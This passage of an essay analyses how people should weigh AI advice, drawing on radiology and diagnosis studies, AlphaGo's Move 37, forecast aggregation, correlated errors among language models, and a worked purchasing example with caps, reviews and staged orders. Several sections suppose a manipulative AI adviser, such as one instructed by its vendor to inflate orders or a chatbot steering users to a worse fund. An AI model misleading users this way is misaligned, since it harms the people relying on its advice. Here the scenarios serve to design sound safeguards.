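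The radiologists ignored that overlap, and the mistake did the most harm when the AI was unsure. If the AI reported 40%, they tended to treat this as a new sign of disease, although they had already seen the image it was based on. They raised their estimates when a careful reasoner would have lowered them. But when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, its advice made them more accurate.

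A rule that discounts confident outputs would have weakened the advice that helped the radiologists and left unchanged the moderate advice that hurt them. The evidence is clear only for confident reports that a disease was absent, because the AI made few confident reports that one was present. The AI was also honest, and a discount like Dworczak and Smolin's is meant for cases in which the AI is not. But a hospital that has chosen its software carefully will usually have an honest AI, and here the discount would have made an existing mistake worse, because the radiologists were already giving the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

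About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI and the rest did worse, so the average hardly changed. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its output, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly.

In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 participants looked for bleeding in 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan three times in separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's conclusion, and with the conclusion plus marks on the scan showing what the AI had found. Ignoring correct advice reduced accuracy more than following wrong advice did.

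The design made that result likely. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026), which covers the trial's publication in *The Lancet Digital Health*, reports that the AI was right in 80% of cases. Participants therefore had four chances to ignore good advice for every chance to follow bad advice. If the AI had been right 20% of the time, the result would probably have been reversed, as it is in the purchasing example.

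The marks on the scans helped. Correct advice with marks raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 84% compared with no AI. A reader who was right 70% of the time without AI, for example, would be right 81% of the time with it. The marked advice didn't significantly shorten reading times, perhaps because readers spent the time checking the marks. They may have accepted more of the correct advice because they could check it.

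*Calibrating Reliance* reports on more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, heart tracings and endoscopy. They gave their own diagnosis first and then saw the AI's. The advice raised their accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and failing to use the AI was more common and more harmful than misusing it. A discount requires people to commit to a decision first, and they may become attached to it. If so, they already discount the AI's advice, and a formal discount would add to that.

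Rejecting an AI's findings whenever it disagrees with doctors can mean missing correct diagnoses, but so can always accepting them. *AI complements radiologists to help improve brain aneurysm detection* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that an AI found 55 aneurysms that radiologists had missed, increasing the number detected by 39%. All 55 would have been missed if the AI had been rejected whenever it disagreed. The AI found 84.6% of all the aneurysms and the radiologists found 71.8%, which implies that there were about 195 in total and that always accepting the AI's judgment would have missed about 30 that the radiologists caught. The radiologists were also more accurate when they identified an aneurysm, at 92.7% against 78.2%.

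### When the AI is far more accurate

The more accurate an AI is relative to the person using it, the more that person loses by discounting its recommendations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a large gap in accuracy between general physicians and the company's system, MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose tests. The system asked questions and ordered tests one step at a time, and correctly diagnosed 83% of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

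If the AI and a doctor each diagnose the same 100 very hard cases, the AI gets 83 right and the doctor gets 36. A doctor who always keeps her own diagnosis therefore gets 47 fewer right than if she had always accepted the AI's. Even if she is right in all 17 cases the AI gets wrong, she is right in only 19 of the other 83, which leaves 64 in which only the AI is right. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the AI at least 79% of the time.

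The gap also determines how suspicious the doctor should be before she ignores the AI altogether. In the table, a manipulative AI always gives a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor either always follows the AI or never does. The last row describes a hypothetical AI only slightly better than the doctor.

| Cases | AI right | Doctor right | Correct diagnoses lost per 100 by ignoring an honest AI | Ignoring the AI is better if the chance that it is manipulative exceeds |
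|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 83% | 36% | 47 | 57% |
| Emergency | 80% | 47% | 33 | 41% |
| Very hard, weaker AI | 46% | 36% | 10 | 22% |

These thresholds are too favorable to the AI in at least two ways. A manipulator can choose the most harmful wrong diagnosis, while an honest mistake may be minor. General physicians are also a weak comparison. The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that specialists or teams would normally handle such cases. If a specialist got 60% right, the threshold in the first row would fall from 57% to 28%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the study was a simulation and didn't establish how patients would fare.

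The direction of the effect doesn't depend on these details. A hospital that set its discount when AI was barely better than its doctors, and never changed it, will lose more correct diagnoses each time the AI improves.

### Move 37

The best-known example of a strange choice by an AI that turned out well is a move in the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On the 37th move of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals hardly ever play at that stage. Some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo's model of human play estimated the chance of a person choosing the move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo won the game, and many professionals came to admire the move.

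A limit based on human behavior would almost certainly have prevented this move. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top tenth of human moves would have played it at most one time in 1,000.

The example proves that a very unusual choice can be good, but it can't show how often that happens, since people remember this move because it worked. In the fourth game of the same match, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also rated at about one in 10,000, and AlphaGo went on to lose. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the program made its mistake on move 79, when it put its chance of winning at about 70%, and that this estimate collapsed only around move 87. Anyone relying on the program during those moves would have been right to discount its confidence.

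AlphaGo also had a single known aim, to win the game, whereas a purchasing adviser may have an interest in the size of the order. An order is also harder to check before acting on it than a mathematical proof. To learn anything about caps from unusual recommendations, the buyer would need a record of every such recommendation, including the forgotten failures. In the purchasing example, the buyer would use that record to check whether more than a third were right.

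### Pushing forecasts outward

Moderate advice should sometimes lead to a decision more extreme than any adviser recommended. Suppose a shortage is initially as likely as not, and three forecasters with separate evidence each put the chance at 70%. Each report multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they raise the odds from 1 to about 12.7, a probability of 93%, even though the average of the three reports is 70%.

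Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why averages tend to be too cautious. One reason is that probabilities stop at 0 and 1. When the right answer is 98%, a forecaster's random error can be large only in the downward direction, so errors pull the average toward the middle. The other is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and is sensibly cautious because of it. The average is just as cautious, although the group as a whole knows more than any member. A simple correction for an average p is

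pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Setting a = 1 changes nothing, and larger values push the result away from 50%. In the three-forecaster example, a = 3 gives the correct 93%.

*Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tests a close variant of this formula. The variant averages the forecasters' log-odds and multiplies the result by a number fitted to past questions. On 69 geopolitical questions with more than 1,300 forecasters, it outperformed several widely used ways of combining forecasts.

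The correction depends on the forecasters having different evidence. If all three read the same report, the answer should stay at 70%. If their evidence partly overlaps and their signals are normally distributed, the right value of a is the number of independent forecasts the panel is equivalent to. Three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to only 1.15 independent ones, so the correction moves 70% to 73%.

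Pushing the average forecast away from 50% can also move it in the wrong direction. Suppose shortages occur in 10% of weeks, and three forecasters with separate evidence each report 30%. Each has found reason to triple the usual chance, and their combined evidence implies 86%. The formula with a = 3 would turn their average of 30% into 7%. It should instead push the average away from the probability everyone started with, which need not be 50% and here is 10%.

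Overconfident forecasters need the opposite treatment. Pushing up the forecasts about the open conjectures, for example, would only have added to their error.

Manipulation is the most serious problem for this method. If two honest forecasters report 50% and a manipulator reports 97%, the plain average is 66%. Combining the three as independent evidence gives 97%, because the honest reports of 50% have no effect on the result.

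A buyer can reduce this risk by capping each report before combining them. If each report is capped at 64%, the manipulator can raise the result only to 64%, while three honest reports of 70% can still raise it above the cap to 85%, not far below the 93% they would justify uncapped. But this works only if the advisers are independent, since three copies of one manipulative model would also reach 85%.

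## What else can a system do with an extreme recommendation?

When the AI recommends 300 units against a plan of 100, the buyer can cap the order, but she learns nothing about demand by doing so. She can instead treat the gap as a reason to check the claim, ask other advisers, look up how the AI did in similar cases, or order a little extra and watch the sales. All of these take time or money that a cap doesn't.

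### Checking the claim

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture with the AI model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture, which dates from 1939 in its general form, is about functions that use polynomials to move points in space. According to the conjecture, if such a function never folds or crushes the space around any point (its "Jacobian determinant" is a nonzero constant), then another polynomial function can move every point back.

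People had good reasons to doubt the announcement. According to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, many people had claimed to prove the conjecture, including two famous mathematicians, and each argument contained a subtle error. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao counts 1,299 equations that a function like Alpöge's has to satisfy, with only 120 numbers that can be adjusted to satisfy them. A brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a function.

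But nobody had to weigh these doubts for long. The function takes three numbers x, y and z and returns three others, the last of which is

2x − 3x²y − x³z

At the point (0, 0, −1/4) this is 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5, which is also 0. The other two outputs match too, so the function sends both points to the same place and has no inverse. The remaining step is to show that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, calls this a tedious but simple calculus exercise. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, give a machine-checked proof dated July 20, the day of the announcement.

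A discount would have been useless here. A mathematician who was 90% sure of the conjecture and let no AI output shift that by more than 20 points would still have been 70% sure of it after doing the arithmetic that refutes it. The AI's motives don't matter, because a manipulative AI can't change the result of the arithmetic.

Most advice is harder to check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checking an answer is often far easier than generating one, but notes that nobody can yet translate a claim like "this drug target is promising" into something a proof checker can handle. Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, is an example. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), says AI identified the target and helped design the molecule. The decisive trial gives 320 patients the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for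 AI-Developed Drug* (2026) reports that the company expects the first results by December 2029.

The order for 300 units falls somewhere in between. Nobody can check next month's demand yet, but the buyer can ask the AI for its reasons. If it answers that a competitor has closed, she can check this with a phone call. She also has to judge whether the closure justifies ordering 300 units, since a manipulative adviser can give true reasons that don't support its recommendation, as a chatbot promoting the worse index fund could.

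Checking a recommendation takes just as long when the AI turns out to be right, and it is hard to tell from the recommendation how long that will be. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a brief answer can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess.

### Asking other advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether people decide better with several AI advisers than with one. In the main experiment, 260 participants each made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a small statistical model that was right in exactly 70% of the cases,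 and GPT-4o wrote the explanation for its advice.

Three AIs were better than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy on incomes rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and median accuracy on dating rose from 64% to 68%. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. If the AIs' errors had been independent, a simple majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three AIs and 84% with five.

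Agreement among the AIs strongly affected what participants did. The table covers the groups with three AIs, in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Switched to the majority: all three agreed | Switched: one AI dissented | Kept a correct answer: all three were wrong | Kept it: two were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
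| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

Following a unanimous panel was usually sensible, because unanimous panels were right more often. But when the whole panel was wrong, following it made participants give up most of their correct answers. On two of the tasks, a single dissenter among five AIs made people less willing to change their answers. A three-to-two split left them no more accurate than before they saw the advice.

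How much a unanimous panel should count depends on how often its members make the same mistakes, and language models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

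*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate. Their votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent voters of the same accuracy. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Item difficulty explained only a small part of this.

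Newer models don't seem to be more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the panel's evidence, from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But a majority vote of the three leading models was more accurate than that of the enlarged panel, at 93.3% against 91.5%, so being different isn't enough reason for a buyer to add a poor adviser. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

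*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) probably has the most relevant figure for a demand forecast. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, so three forecasts were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper suggests that the models are trained on much of the same internet text, get similar training from human feedback, and have similar designs. If that text contains an outdated view of the market, each model can learn it separately.

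Models can also share gaps in their knowledge. After the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture came out, Cook asked Claude about it, and Claude replied that no counterexample had been found. A second AI may likewise tell a buyer that a competitor is still open when it closed last week, and that would be a poor reason to reject the first AI's advice.

Other models are probably a better check on manipulation than on shared mistakes. If a vendor has instructed its AI to favor large orders, a model from an unconnected company has no such instruction and may well recommend 120. The buyer should ask it for its own forecast without mentioning the 300. She should also choose the panel herself because, as Tsuchiya and Baba warn, anyone can create an artificial majority by copying an AI many times. Against shared mistakes, another model is less useful than information that none of the models have,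 such as what a salesperson heard from the competitor's customers this week.

### Looking up similar cases

The AI's past recommendations are another source of evidence. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested which figures from such a record help people. They asked 272 participants to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. One group worked alone. The other groups saw predictions from an AI that was right in 32 of the 40 cases, and some of these groups also saw additional information.

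| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, overall accuracy, and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. A figure that changes from case to case might help people find the eight wrong answers, while knowing that an AI is right 80% of the time doesn't. The gains were small, though, since a participant who accepted every answer would have scored 80%.

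*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article for clinicians by several of the same researchers, describes the figures for similar cases as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results don't support this. The researchers had chosen the cases so that both the similar-case figure and the confidence figure were misleadingly high for half of the AI's errors. On those errors, the similar-case figure multiplied the odds that a participant would follow the wrong answer by 1.9, compared with seeing the answer alone. The confidence figure multiplied them by 2.8, though the difference between the two figures could be due to chance. On the other errors, where both figures were low, the similar-case figure cut the odds of following the AI by 45% and the confidence figure cut them by 39%.

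A buyer can use past orders to calculate how often the AI was right in similar cases. Suppose 95 of its last 100 recommendations were right, but only two of the six that were at least double the plan. For an order of 300, the relevant record is two out of six. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 78%. At the earlier costs of $2 for a missing unit and $1 for an unsold one, the order is worth placing only if the rate is above one third, and six cases are too few to tell whether it is. Records of similar cases are most useful for moderately unusual advice, because there are more past examples of it than of extreme advice.

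Confidence scores are available even when there are no similar cases, but the buyer should rescale them first if she can. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, well-calibrated scores improved the decisions of 184 people solving logic puzzles.

### Acting in small steps

Sometimes the cheapest way to test a recommendation is to follow part of it. Suppose again that demand for the month will be either 100 or 300 units, spread evenly over four weeks. The buyer orders 150 and checks sales after one week, when she will have sold either 25 or 75. If she has sold 75, she pays an extra delivery charge of $30 to order another 150, which arrive a week later. The first 150 last exactly two weeks, so she loses no sales.

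Ordering in two steps costs $50 in unsold parts if demand is 100, and $30 if demand is 300. A cap of 50 also leads to an order of 150, but no second order, so it costs $300 if demand is 300. On average, ordering in two steps is cheaper than following the AI outright unless the AI has more than an 83% chance of being right, and cheaper than ignoring the AI unless that chance is below 12%.

The size of the first step depends on how quickly the buyer can learn and react. If the second delivery took two weeks instead of one, the first order would have to last three weeks. The buyer would then order 225 units, and would be left with $125 of unsold parts if the AI were wrong.

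Drug trials also work in steps. According to GeneOnline, 71 patients took part in a smaller trial of rentosertib before the large one. Insilico Medicine reports that lung capacity in the group on the highest daily dose improved by an average of 98.4 milliliters after 12 weeks. That result justified a longer trial with more patients, but not putting the drug on the market.

The evidence between steps has to come from something the AI doesn't control. The buyer should check the sales figures herself instead of asking the AI how the first week went, and base the second order on those figures, not on the size of the first order. She also has to be able to stop after the first step. Signing a five-year contract for 300 units a month commits her to the whole purchase on the first day, even though the units arrive monthly.

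### When is a review worth its cost?

If the buyer has to order everything at once, she can have someone review the recommendation first. Let p be the chance that the AI is right, a the chance that the reviewer reaches the right conclusion, c the cost of the reviewer's time, and d the cost of sales lost to the delay if demand is 300. The company orders 300 if the reviewer approves and 100 otherwise. A wrong rejection costs $400 and a wrong approval costs $200, so the average cost is

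c + p · [d + 400(1 − a)] + (1 − p) · 200(1 − a)

If the review costs $40, the delay costs $20, and the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the formula simplifies to 60 + 40p dollars.

| Chance that the AI is right | Ignore it | Cap of 50 | Follow it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $20 | $62.50 | $190 | $62 |
| 20% | $80 | $100 | $160 | $68 |
| 50% | $200 | $175 | $100 | $80 |
| 80% | $320 | $250 | $40 | $92 |

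The review beats the cap whenever the AI has more than about a 5% chance of being right, but the cap is never the cheapest option in this example. The review is the cheapest of the four options only when that chance is between 17% and 58%. Outside that range, the buyer already knows enough that a review would seldom improve her decision.

These results depend most on the reviewer's accuracy. When the AI is as likely to be right as wrong, the reviewer has to be right more than 58% of the time to beat the cap and more than 83% of the time to beat following the AI. Reviewers who have already seen the AI's answer may fall well short of that. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that in the experiments where AI advice made people less willing to say "I don't know", their accuracy fell from 27% to 9% while their confidence rose from 30%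 to 76%. The questions were about visual details in films, and the AI was usually wrong. A company could therefore ask the reviewer "Has the competitor closed, and where are its customers going?" without revealing that the AI recommended 300.

The value of a review also depends on the cost of delay. If waiting cost $200 in lost sales instead of $20, the review would cost $170 on average at even odds, barely less than the cap and much more than following the AI. The company can avoid some of the lost sales by ordering the planned 100 units immediately and holding only the other 200 for review.

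A reviewer's time costs roughly the same whatever the order is worth. This review would be worth up to $60 at even odds and with the original delay. If each part were worth a hundredth as much, the review would be worth only 60 cents, which wouldn't cover the time it takes to phone a competitor. A company with thousands of cheap parts therefore can't review every unusual order, and trying to would also cause alert fatigue. It could review the orders with the most money at stake and apply an automatic rule to the rest.

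The best response also depends on whether the company can undo the decision and how soon it has to act.

| Can someone check the advice in time? | Can the company undo the decision? | Is it urgent? | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Check, then accept or reject the advice in full | A claim that a competitor has closed |
| No | Yes | No | Act in small steps and watch the results | Extra stock in two deliveries |
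| No | Yes | Yes | Take a limited first step now and adjust it later | A part that may run out this week |
| No | No | No | Wait, and look for independent evidence and similar cases | A five-year supply contract |
| No | No | Yes | Limit the change to a loss the company can afford | A supplier's last stock, on sale until tonight |

The last row is the hardest because doing nothing may be as irreversible as acting. If the supplier's stock sells out tonight and the AI was right, the company can't get those parts next week at any price. The buyer then has to compare the two possible losses, and a small order is the cautious choice only if running out would cost less than being stuck with the parts.
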